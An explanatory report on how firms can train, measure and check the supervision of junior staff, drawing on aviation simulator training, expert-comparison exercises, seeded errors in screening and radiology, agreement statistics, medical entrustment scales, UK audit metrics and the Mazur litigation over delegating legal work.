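These experiments are decent evidence for showing beginners examples before asking them to practise. But they used algebra problems, which have one right answer, unlike many supervision decisions, so they don't show how much examples would improve a paralegal's judgement.

### Practising a whole flight

Airlines use a much more elaborate kind of scenario called line-oriented flight training (LOFT), which US airlines began using in the 1970s. A full crew flies a trip in a simulator in real time, from the paperwork before departure to the landing. The instructor plays the air traffic controllers and introduces a problem, but doesn't stop the flight to help. For instance, an electrical fault might leave the crew to choose between a nearby airport in bad weather and a distant one in good weather. Afterwards the crew and the instructor discuss what happened, often with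 a video. Nobody passes or fails, which makes it easier for crews to admit mistakes. Airlines test crews in separate graded sessions.

Early simulator research showed why crews needed to practise whole scenarios. In NASA's *A Simulator Study of the Interaction of Pilot Workload with Errors, Vigilance, and Decisions*, H. P. Ruffell Smith (1979) had professional crews fly a realistic trip in a simulator. The crews varied widely in how many errors they made and in the speed and order of their decisions. The differences in their decisions seemed to depend on how well the captain used the people and information available, a skill that pilots can't practise just by rehearsing a single manoeuvre.

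Some evidence suggests that the training changes what crews do at work. Robert Helmreich and colleagues put observers in cockpits on ordinary flights and reported in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999) that crews worked together better after teamwork training that included LOFT and regular refreshers. However, the crews knew that someone was watching, and the effect of LOFT is hard to separate from that of the rest of the training. In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of airline teamwork training and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had made flying safer.

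### Comparing answers with experts

Few firms can build a simulator, and most don't have enough experts to coach every junior. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York City's fire department, devised a cheaper method that the psychologist Gary Klein later developed as ShadowBox. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options, such as possible actions, goals or pieces of information to look for, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and look for anything the experts noticed that they missed. Where the experts disagreed, trainees may also see the minority view.

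*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) reports Hintze's test of the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers, who each worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 officers who had been seeing the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, and the other 15 scored 73.6. Hintze didn't adjust for the officers' starting scores, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand.

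Klein and Borders then tried the method without an instructor. About 60 Marines worked through four scenarios about dealing with civilians, including one in which they had to calm a crowd after Marines had accidentally shot into it and injured three children. Marines who saw the experts' answers made the same first choice as the panel on 46% of decisions in the first scenario and 59% in the last. Those who never saw the answers finished on 44%. Klein and Borders describe the gap between the groups as a 28% improvement, but 28% matches theDfeedback group's own gain from the first scenario to the last, and the gap between the groups is closer to 34%. The Marines with feedback matched the experts on only about half a decision more per scenario, which is a smaller effect than either percentage makes it sound, because each scenario had only three or four decision points. Eight of the 29 who got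 feedback did worse at the end than at the start.

The two groups also may not have been fully comparable. Klein and Borders say they assigned the Marines at random, but everyone who got feedback was at one base, while about half the others were at a second base. In a later trial, 30 army officers used the same scenarios on tablets, and their agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 58% in less than an hour. That trial had no comparison group.

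Klein and Borders acknowledge that none of the three trials measured what participants did at work. The scores also depend on who counts as an expert. The panel for the Marines' scenarios started with eight experts, but the researchers dropped five because their answers didn't reflect the trust-building approach that the training was meant to teach. This was defensible because those five had little experience of cooperating with civilians. However, it means the scores measure how far the Marines adopted that approach, not whether it works better in a real village. Klein and Borders both have ties to a company named after the method, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence than another of theirs.

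A small firm could still borrow the idea by having three partners answer a case separately and write down their reasons before the case goes to the juniors. If the partners disagree, the firm has found a vague rule, and it would be unfair to blame a junior for misreading it.

### Planting known errors in live work

A training session doesn't show how carefully someone checks work on an ordinary day. A supervisor can test this with a seeded error, a known mistake placed in the work to see whether the checker notices it.

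Airports do this with threat image projection, a system that occasionally adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag during screening. When the screener spots it, the system reveals that it was a test. Many countries require such a system, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

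Airports need the fake threats because real bombs are too rare to show how good a screener is. After a year without bombs, a screener who would have caught every one has the same record as a screener who would have caught none. Similarly, when a partner reviews her junior's letters and finds nothing wrong, the letters may be good, or she may have stopped reading them closely.

Seeded errors would let her estimate how many real errors she misses. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in a month's letters, and she finds 14 of them along with 35 real ones. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, she catches about 70%, so there were probably around 50 real errors and she missed about 15. This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would mean she missed between about 6 and 38 real errors.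 If the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones, she probably missed more than the estimate suggests.

The airport system changes only the picture, so the bag is no more dangerous than before. But a wrong date in a client's letter is a real mistake until someone removes it, so the colleague needs to record every planted error and remove them all before the letters leave the office. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe recalls wanting to slip test cases into radiologists' normal work at hospitals. One computer system would have billed someone for them, and another would have alerted the state board of health, which would have been a felony.

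### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe wanted to test radiologists because of an earlier experiment. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

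Fleck and Mitroff found the same pattern in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, but questioned what it meant. People missed 10% of tools when half the images had one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when 2% did. A second group, who could press a key to take back their previous answer, missed only 4%, 10% and 10% at those three frequencies. Many people had evidently seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't matter when people can correct themselves. That goes further than their data, because the rise from 4% to 10% could be a real effect that an experiment with only ten people per group can't confirm.

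Slips of the finger also can't explain many of the misses in radiology, where doctors typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal breast-screening work of a Boston hospital. They added only one or two a week over nine months so that cancer remained rare, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers, compared with about 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a single session.

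The largest review so far suggests that people looking for rare things can still recognise them but want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts towards "absent", so the average shift is probably somewhat too high, but selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

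A supervisor may therefore be more likely to miss an error from a good junior than from a careless one. If one letter in 200 contains a serious mistake, she will get used to finding nothing. Knowing about the effect doesn't seem to protect people. Wolfe told the Association for Psychological Science that he still misses rare targets when he takes part in his own experiments. Most of this research used pictures, though, and often gave people only a few seconds with each, so the effect could be smaller for someone reading a contract.

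### Do seeded errors make people more careful?

Planting errors makes errors less rare, so it might improve checking as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment with 81 students, the proportion of real targets they found rose from 68.7% to 74.4% when the researchers mixed in extra searches that always contained a target. Most of the gain was for the kind of target the researchers planted most often. In another experiment with two kinds of target, planting only one kind did not make students better at finding the other.

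Eye-tracking suggested that this happened because the students looked first at objects that resembled the targets they had seen most. A reviewer whose colleague plants only wrong dates may likewise get better at finding wrong dates but not at noticing a missing clause. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of searches from a phone game about airport screening and found that players were worst at detecting the items that hardly ever appeared. Rare errors are a particular worry because a colleague is also least likely to think of planting them.

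Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only adding bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserting test cases was no better at catching cancers than having two people screen every case. A supervisor therefore has a stronger reason to use seeded errors for measurement than for improving her team's attention.

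Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they miss a planted target. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. It seems best to tell a reviewer about the planted errors she missed, but not to confirm each time that a letter had no errors.

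### How to write a scenario

A scenario starts with a trigger, the event that makes a decision necessary. The author then sets out the facts the person knew at the time, stops where that person has to decide, and lists the defensible answers. Finally, the author changes one fact so that the answer reverses. Here is a short case about when a junior should escalate.

*Priya, a first-year auditor, is checking whether a client approved 25 invoices before paying them. An invoice for £4,800 has no approval signature. The client's accounts clerk explains that the manager was on holiday, and offers to get it signed now. Priya's instructions allow her to record missing paperwork herself. The senior auditor is in a meeting until four. What should Priya do?*

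She can record the missing approval, keep a copy of the unsigned invoice, carry on with the sample and mention it to the senior at four. If she is unsure, interrupting the meeting is also defensible, although it would take a few minutes of everyone's time. She shouldn't accept the new signature and mark the invoice as approved, because a signature added today doesn't show that anyone approved the payment at the time.

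*Now suppose that Priya saw the payroll this morning and notices that the supplier's bank account is the same as the clerk's.* She should interrupt the meeting immediately and not discuss the match with the clerk, because she may have found a fraud and the clerk could destroy the evidence.

The amount, the missing signature and the clerk's explanation are the same in both versions, so a trainee can see that none of them settles the question. The wording also matters, because a trainee who read at the start that "Priya is about to overlook a fraud" wouldn't have to spot it. Some irrelevant details help too, because real files are full of them.

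A pair of cases like this can clarify a rule such as "escalate serious problems promptly". The choice of example matters because people often follow an example rather than the rule it illustrates. In *Do Written Instructions Need Examples?*, Jo-Anne LeFevre and Peter Dixon (1986) gave people instructions for solving puzzles along with an example that contradicted them. In most of the experiments, people usually followed the example. If a firm's only example of a serious problem is a £2 million fraud, its staff may decide that £4,800 isn't worth mentioning, however the rule is worded. Cases on both sides of the threshold reduce that risk. Regulators such as the SRA publish case studies partly to clarify their rules, and AI developers use scenarios to test how their systems behave.

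### Where scenarios mislead

People who write scenarios often base them on a complaint or an accident, so they already know the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff found that people who were told the outcome of an event thought it had been more likely than people who weren't told, and mostly didn't realise that the knowledge had influenced them. A warning sign that looks obvious in a case study may have been one of fifty unusual things the junior saw that week.

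An author can check for this by giving a draft to a colleague who doesn't know the outcome. The collection should also include cases where the junior was right to carry on, and cases where she escalated but nothing was wrong. If every story ends in disaster, trainees will learn to escalate everything, and their supervisor will have less time for the cases that need her.

Trainees can also learn the answers without learning to recognise the situation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. When emergencies such as a stall came up the way pilots usually practise them, the pilots responded well and in much the same way. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses varied much more, and some were slow or wrong. Changing the details each year and including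 sessions in which nothing goes wrong would make it harder to rehearse the answers.

A related problem is that people often fail to apply a lesson to a case that looks different. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays strong enough to damage healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. Only about 10% of people solve the tumour problem unaided, compared with about 30% after reading the story and about 75% once someone hints that the story is relevant. Most of the people who fail without the hint have understood the lesson well enough, but don't think to use it.

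Asking trainees to compare cases seems to help. Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner (1999) taught management students a negotiating strategy using two cases with different subjects. They report in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* that students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as those who studied them one at a time. The later negotiation was still a classroom exercise, but comparing cases takes almost no extra effort. An audit firm could discuss Priya's invoice alongside a case about an expenses claim.

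Test results need the same caution, because someone who does well on test cases may not do well at work. Among American radiologists who read mammograms, the correlation between finding cancers in a test set and finding them in practice was at most 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match. For test sets that contained more cancers, it was close to zero. This may be because people search differently when they expect to find something. An exam made up entirely of suspicious invoices would probably be a poor guide to what Priya would notice in a file where almost everything is fine.

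## How can supervisors agree on what counts as success?

Two partners at a firm can read the same letter and disagree about whether it is good enough to send. Until they settle that, the firm can't tell whether a new checklist or a set of practice cases has improved anything. They also have to decide whether they are grading the letter or the supervision, because a good letter doesn't prove that anyone supervised the work well.

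### Good work and good supervision

A partner with excellent paralegals may have clean files without reading any of them. Another partner, who takes on beginners, will see far more mistakes, but if she catches nine in ten before they reach a client, she is supervising well. A firm that compared the two by counting mistakes in their teams' drafts would wrongly rank the first partner higher.

Medical records can mislead in the same way. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, a study of one hospital's operations, found a much higher risk of medication errors when a trainee gave the anaesthetic under an attending physician (a fully trained senior doctor) than when an attending managed the case. Supervision probably didn't cause the extra errors, since beginners make more mistakes. To judge the supervision, researchers would need to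 know how many mistakes the trainees made and how many of those the attendings stopped in time.

A firm can use three numbers to describe how well a supervisor checks work. Her **hit rate** is the share of errors in the work that she finds. Her **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound items that she objects to. The **time to correction** runs from when someone makes an error to when someone fixes it.

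Suppose her team writes 200 letters, and ten contain a serious error. She sends back 16 letters, seven of which contain a serious error. Her hit rate is seven out of ten, or 70%, and her false-alarm rate is nine out of 190, or about 5%. The firm needs both figures, because a supervisor who sent back every letter would have a perfect hit rate.

The same supervisor will look fussier as her team improves. If only two of the 200 letters had errors and her two rates stayed the same, she would send back about 11 letters, and on average only one or two of those would contain errors. Her judgement would be no worse, but her juniors might start to ignore her objections.

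The firm can estimate the supervisor's hit rate by planting known errors, as airports do, or by having a second person read a sample of the letters in full. Someone else also has to review her objections to see which were justified.

The time taken to correct an error matters mainly in relation to when the error takes effect. A wrong date in a letter does no harm if someone fixes it before the letter goes out, even if that takes three days, but it may lose the case if the letter has already been sent. Average correction time can also mislead, because it leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. The firm that gave wrong advice on leases for more than five years would have had an excellent average until it discovered the problem. A safer measure is the share of known errors corrected before the work left the office.

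### Structure, process and outcome

Most discussions of how to measure professional work start from *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005), first published in 1966. In it, the physician Avedis Donabedian divided measures of care into three kinds. Structure covers the setting, such as equipment and staff qualifications. Process covers what staff do for the patient, and outcome covers what happens to the patient. The hospital examples below come from *Exploring variation in quality of care and clinical outcomes between neonatal units*, which sorts the measures in a British audit of care for newborn babies.

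| Kind of measure | In the newborn audit | In a law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Nurse staffing | Number of paralegals per solicitor |
| Process | Whether the mother received steroids before the birth | Whether someone compared the letter with the lease |
| Outcome | Deaths | Whether the client lost money through bad advice |

Everybody cares about outcomes, and Donabedian calls them the "ultimate validators" of whether care works. But he also says they are hard to use, because patients get better or worse for many reasons besides their care, and some results take decades to appear. He adds that poor outcomes can show that something is wrong without showing where.

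Bad outcomes are also often too rare to guide supervisors. The anaesthesia study found medication errors in about 0.1% of operations, and none caused permanent harm. A hospital that performs 2,000 operations a year would expect two such errors. Even if nothing changed, it would record one or none in about two years out of five, so a supervisor could learn very little from one good year after introducing a new check. Researchers have the same difficulty. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* cites a 2001 finding that only 0.7% of articles in leading medical education journals measured performance by patient outcomes.

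Process measures are available sooner than outcome measures and show what to fix. A supervisor can find out this afternoon whether anyone compared the letter with the lease. But the measure is useful only if the step matters, which someone eventually has to establish from outcomes. Structure is the easiest to count and the furthest from the result, and Donabedian warns that its link to either process or outcome is often not well established.

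Some measures track intermediate outcomes. The newborn audit counts a baby's temperature on admission as one, because being warm is a result of good care and also helps prevent worse problems. A law firm could count how often a court sends back a filing. Courts send back filings more often than clients lose cases over bad ones, and the firm hears about it within days.

Process measures usually come from records, which can be wrong. Donabedian describes a hospital whose pathologist reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65% of tissue samples. An investigator found that the true figure was between 5 and 8%. Anyone who judged the surgeons' decisions from those reports would have thought far too many operations were justified. In another study, reviewers who interviewed the doctors as well as reading the records changed their verdict on 12.6% of cases, though a doctor defending his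 own decision isn't neutral.

People also want measures for different purposes. *The year of transparency* explains that patients want to make informed decisions, clinicians want to see where they can improve, and insurers want value for money. A law firm's clients, partners and insurer differ similarly, so supervisors should agree on who will use a measure before they decide how to calculate it.

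### Do two supervisors mean the same thing by "pass"?

Two supervisors can find out by grading the same files separately and comparing the results. Here are their grades for 100 files:

| | Second supervisor passes | Second supervisor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First supervisor passes** | 80 | 8 |
| **First supervisor fails** | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 files, which sounds good. But both of them pass nearly everything, so they would agree on most files even if they graded without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first supervisor passes 88% of files and the second passes 87%, so by chance they would both pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% and both fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%. That makes 78.12% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

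kappa = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.31 is poor for a decision that matters. The table shows that both supervisors failed only five of the 20 files that at least one of them failed. A junior with a borderline file could therefore pass or fail depending on which supervisor reads it.

Kappa depends on the share of files that are bad, so two firms with equally consistent supervisors can get different values. If the supervisors had both passed 45 files and both failed 40, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85%, but kappa would have been about 0.70. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 files, a kappa of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.63. Nor does a high kappa show that the supervisors are right, since two who share a mistaken idea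 of the law can agree perfectly.

The 15 disputed files are more useful than the number. If the second supervisor had failed all 15 and the first had passed them, the second would simply be stricter, and they could settle on a common threshold. But each passed some files that the other failed, so they probably care about different things. Perhaps one fails any letter that leaves out the deadline for an appeal, while the other fails letters that the client wouldn't understand. They can turn these concerns into success criteria, such as "the letter gives every deadline in the next three months", and then grade a new set of files, since regrading the old ones would mostly test their memory of the discussion. AI developers who use rubrics to grade a system's output need to check agreement in the same way.

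### How many files should a supervisor read?

Once supervisors agree on what a faulty file is, they can work out how many to read. If a proportion *p* of the files are faulty, a file picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such files are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty file is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of files are faulty, a supervisor who reads ten has about a 40% chance of finding a faulty one. She needs to read 59 for a 95% chance, or 299 if only 1% are faulty. If she reads 59 files and finds nothing wrong, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are faulty, but not that none are.

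The formula assumes that she picks files at random, that there are many more files than she reads, and that she recognises every fault she sees. If there are only 100 files and five are faulty, reading 45 is enough for a 95% chance of finding one. But if she misses 30% of the faults she sees, reading 59 files from a large pool gives her only an 88% chance, and she would need to read 85 to reach 95%.

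Random selection is the assumption people break most easily. A supervisor who reads the files her juniors bring her, or those on top of the pile, can't use the formula. She may have a good reason not to choose at random. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, mostly inspects audits that seem risky or that matter most to the market. In the inspections covered by its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, the FRC also sampled lower-risk audits from the six largest firms to get a more representative picture. It found no significant difference in quality between the two groups.

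This result suggests that the FRC's usual selection doesn't make the large firms look much worse than they are, and that audits rated high-risk aren't necessarily the ones that auditors do badly. A supervisor could likewise split her reading time between risky files and random ones. If she keeps the two sets of results separate, she can use the random files to estimate how common faults are and to check whether the files she considers risky have more of them.

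### How doctors grade trainees

Medicine has some of the most developed agreed measures of how much supervision someone needs. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a job into "entrustable professional activities", which *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers* describes as units of work that a supervisor can hand over once someone is competent to do them. For each activity, the supervisor says how closely she would need to watch the trainee, including whether she would leave the room, instead of rating him "good" or "excellent".

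*Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* describes a scale that ten Cate developed with two colleagues. At level 1, the supervisor wouldn't trust the student to do the task at all. At level 2, she would need to be in the room. At level 3, she could be elsewhere but would double-check all the findings, and at level 5, the student could work unsupervised. Supervisors in the study first had to say whether they had directly observed the student with patients, which makes it harder to grade someone on reputation.

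Hospitals don't all rate trainees on the same scale. On the scale in *Vertically integrated medical education and the readiness for practice of graduates*, level 4 means a trainee can work independently, and level 5 means he can supervise others. A hospital that received a trainee rated "level 5" would need to know which scale his last supervisor had used.

The evidence on reliability is encouraging but thin. In *Development and Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Assessment Scale*, two assessors watched the same new nurse practitioners in Taiwan, and their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.87. Like kappa, this measure is 1 when assessors agree perfectly, but it suits scales with many points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 0.96, so the true figure could be mediocre or excellent. *Development of an Assessment for Entrustable Professional Activity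 (EPA) 10* reports that assessors using a scale for medical students handling emergencies reached acceptable agreement in three of four simulated cases. The guidelines in *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills* conclude that entrustment scales may be better than older ones running from "poor" to "excellent", but that "the verdict is still out".

These studies mostly tested whether two people watching the same performance give it the same score. A supervisor who decides to let a trainee work unsupervised is predicting how the trainee will do next week with a different patient, which is harder.

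Surgeons also have a scale for behaviour, called Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS). According to *The Utility of Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) as an Assessment Tool*, its designers interviewed 27 consultant surgeons in Scotland about difficult operations. They drew four categories from the interviews: situation awareness, decision-making, communication and teamwork, and leadership. Each category has three elements, with examples of good and bad behaviour, and assessors score each element from 1 to 4. The examples matter most for agreement, because surgeons differ on what "shows leadership" means.

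*Teamwork Assessment Tools in Modern Surgical Practice* describes a study in which 100 staff made 715 assessments of 85 surgical trainees. Trainees with higher NOTSS scores also tended to score higher on two other surgical assessment scales, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.58. This may well be because good surgeons communicate better, but an assessor who is impressed by a trainee's stitching may also give him a higher score for leadership. We can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

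On a similar scale for anaesthetists, total scores were more reliable than scores for individual elements. In *The reliability and usability of the Anesthesiologists’ Non-Technical Skills (ANTS) system*, two raters scored videos of 30 anaesthetists in simulated resuscitations. Their intraclass correlation was 0.68 for the total score, 0.37 to 0.67 for individual elements, and 0.50 for the change in a person's score between two scenarios. A supervisor could reasonably use the total to start a conversation with a trainee, but shouldn't tell him that he has improved at one element just because his score went from 2 to 3.

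### What audit firms publish

Audit has a set of agreed measures for whole firms. The FRC's *Firm Metrics July 2026* gives data from 12 firms on measures such as staff workload, how many staff each partner supervises, and how much of the work partners do themselves. The FRC used to call these audit quality indicators. "Partner" includes other people authorised to sign an audit opinion. The table covers the six largest firms.

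| Firm | Audit staff per partner | Partners' share of audit hours | Inspected audits needing at most limited improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDO | 14.2 | 5.7% | 50% |
| Deloitte | 15 | 4.3% | 90% |
| EY | 19 | 4% | 90% |
| Forvis Mazars | 14 | 4.5% | 70% |
| KPMG | 19.2 | 6% | 95% |
| PwC | 19 | 4% | 89% |

A narrow span of supervision doesn't guarantee good audits. BDO and Forvis Mazars have the narrowest spans in the table but the worst inspection results. BDO's partners also do a larger share of the work than partners at any other firm in the table except KPMG. These figures don't show that partners make audits worse, because six firms are too few to show a pattern, the FRC inspected only 10 to 20 audits at each, and a firm with poor results may respond by giving partners more to do. KPMG also points out that the number of staff per partner depends on how a firm is organised, for example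 on how much work it sends to offshore centres.

The FRC says that the figures are not "mechanistically linked to audit quality" and publishes them to help companies question their auditors. Its inspections suggest that the timing of senior review would be more useful to measure, since one common cause of poor audits was that senior reviewers got involved too late to challenge the work properly. A partner can contribute 6% of the hours on an audit but work them all in the last week. A firm could therefore record when a partner first reviewed each difficult judgement and how long the team then had to act on the review.

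Surveys are a weaker guide. At BDO, 93.8% of audit staff responses about commitment to audit quality were favourable, one of the highest figures among the 12 firms. Similarly, in a study Donabedian reported, staff and local people rated hospitals' quality of care "very good" or better in 89% of cases.

Audit firms grade their own audits on different scales. Deloitte has three grades and gave its top one, "compliant", to 94.6% of the audits it reviewed. BDO has four and gave its top one, "good", to 19.5%. BDO's second grade, "acceptable", would probably count as compliant at some other firms, so comparing top grades would be meaningless.

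### Does closer supervision reduce errors?

Few randomised trials have tested supervision itself. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of one at Massachusetts General Hospital. Over nine months, 22 attending physicians each worked under two arrangements, in random order. Under standard supervision, they saw every new patient, but after that heard about the patient from the trainees in a meeting room. Under closer supervision, they also joined the trainees' daily rounds to see patients already in hospital.

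Trained nurses looked for possible errors in the patients' charts. Four physicians then classified each one without knowing which arrangement had applied, according to a copy of the trial's registration on MedPath. They counted near misses as well as harm that staff could have prevented.

The error rate was 15% lower with closer supervision than with standard supervision (91.1 versus 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The researchers had expected closer supervision to improve both safety and education, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Effect of Intensive Inpatient Attending Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*.

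The trial does not rule out a benefit from closer supervision. The medical educator Jason Frank points out in *See One, Do One, Call Me Later* that the researchers designed it to detect a 40% difference. Few changes to a ward routine could achieve that. Based on the p-value, the results are consistent with anything from about a third fewer errors to about 10% more. A true reduction of 15% would mean one fewer error for roughly every 60 days of patient care, which many hospitals would welcome.

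The effect on the trainees was clearer. First-year trainees, called interns, spoke for 55 minutes during rounds when an attending was present and 64 minutes when none was, although the time spent on these patients was the same. With an attending present, 72% of interns felt autonomous, compared with 91% without one. Among more senior trainees, the shares were 58% and 97%. But all the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they joined the rounds, compared with 80% when they didn't.

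Trainees who said less did not necessarily learn less. An intern may say less because a senior doctor has taken over, or because she is listening to someone who knows more. Frank notes that the trial didn't measure how well anyone taught. It also took place in one hospital, with highly rated teachers, and excluded the summer months, when new interns arrive and closer supervision might help most.

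Standard supervision at this hospital was already fairly close because an attending saw each new patient, so the trial can't show what would happen if supervisors stopped checking altogether. It also didn't measure what share of mistakes the attendings caught. If the attendings had noted each mistake they caught on rounds, Finn and colleagues could have seen whether there were few mistakes to catch or whether the attendings were missing them.

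### When people are rewarded for a measure

A good measure often becomes less reliable once a firm ties bonuses to it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. Suppose audits tend to be better when partners spend more time on them, because the partners are reading difficult files. If the firm starts paying partners for hours, some will sit through more meetings and record the time. The hours will rise without improving the audits, and the firm will no longer be able to use them to tell who is reading carefully.

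People can also improve a figure by choosing easier cases. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that the sickest patients did worse as a result. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment includes everything doctors know about their patients. Similarly, if a law firm rewarded paralegals for files without errors, they might avoid the complicated ones.

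Some organisations meet a target by changing what they record. English ambulance services had a target of reaching most life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some services recorded far more arrivals just before eight minutes than just after. Faster driving is unlikely to produce that pattern, which suggests that some services changed the times they recorded.

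Supervisors can easily distort the measures used to judge their work. If a firm credits a supervisor for each error she finds, she can send letters back over commas, and if it credits her for a low error count, she can stop looking for errors. If it rewards quick correction, she can delay logging an error until she has fixed it. If it rewards agreement between supervisors, two of them can compare notes before they grade.

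A firm can make its measures harder to game by pairing them so that inflating one worsens another. For example, a supervisor who complains about commas will raise her hit rate only if commas count as errors; otherwise, she will raise her false-alarm rate. It also helps if someone else picks the files at random and grades them, and if nobody knows the selection in advance. The firm should still read some whole files without scoring them, to look for problems that its measures leave out.

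Lower stakes also help, though they weaken the incentive to improve. UK audit firms supply their figures to the FRC voluntarily and face no penalty for a high number of staff per partner, so they have less reason to manipulate that number or to change it. In the United States, the audit regulator proposed making firms report a large set of similar figures, then withdrew the plan in February 2025. Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics* quotes the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, which had argued that the requirements would harm investors and called the withdrawal "the right one". Accountants had an interest in avoiding the paperwork, but they may also have been right that investors would read too much into the numbers.

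A sensible compromise for a supervisor in an ordinary firm is to use the figures to decide which files and people to look at more closely, and to base pay and discipline on what she finds.

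## What have regulators and professional bodies produced?

Regulators have mostly told supervisors what to achieve and left them to work out how. They publish principles, lists of risks and illustrative cases, but very few figures that supervisors could compare their own work with. The SRA rewrote its guidance for solicitors in June 2026, after the courts rejected its view of what solicitors may delegate. Comparing the two versions shows what the SRA changed when it had to accept more delegation.

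### How a dispute over fees became a case about supervision

Mazur began when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys claimed unpaid fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Another firm, Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors, issued the claim. According to Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026), Peter Middleton signed the particulars of claim, the document that sets out a claimant's case, although he had no practising certificate. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, objected that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

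The couple won in the High Court in September 2025. In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Charles Russell Speechlys LLP* (2025), Mr Justice Sheldon held that someone like Middleton could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but couldn't conduct it himself, even under supervision. He also quashed a £10,000 costs order against them, Local Government Lawyer reported. The SRA and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, had argued for this reading of the Legal Services Act 2007. Conducting litigation without authorisation is a criminal offence under the Act, so firms that had delegated such work for years had to worry that their staff were breaking the law.

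The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) appealed, and the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 31 March 2026. According to the summary of the judgment, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), solicitors had delegated work to unqualified staff long before the Act, and the Act did not change this. The House of Lords had recognised the practice as early as 1883. A solicitor could therefore delegate any task in a lawsuit if she kept responsibility for it and supervised it properly.

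The judges gave only a rough idea of what proper supervision involves and left the details to the regulators. Sometimes the solicitor will need to approve each step in advance. For routine work, it may be enough to meet the staff regularly and check samples of their work. *Mazur Matters 58* (Civil Litigation Brief, 2026) pointed out that this put the SRA in an awkward position, because the regulator had argued for a much narrower role for unqualified staff and now had to define how to supervise them in a wider one.

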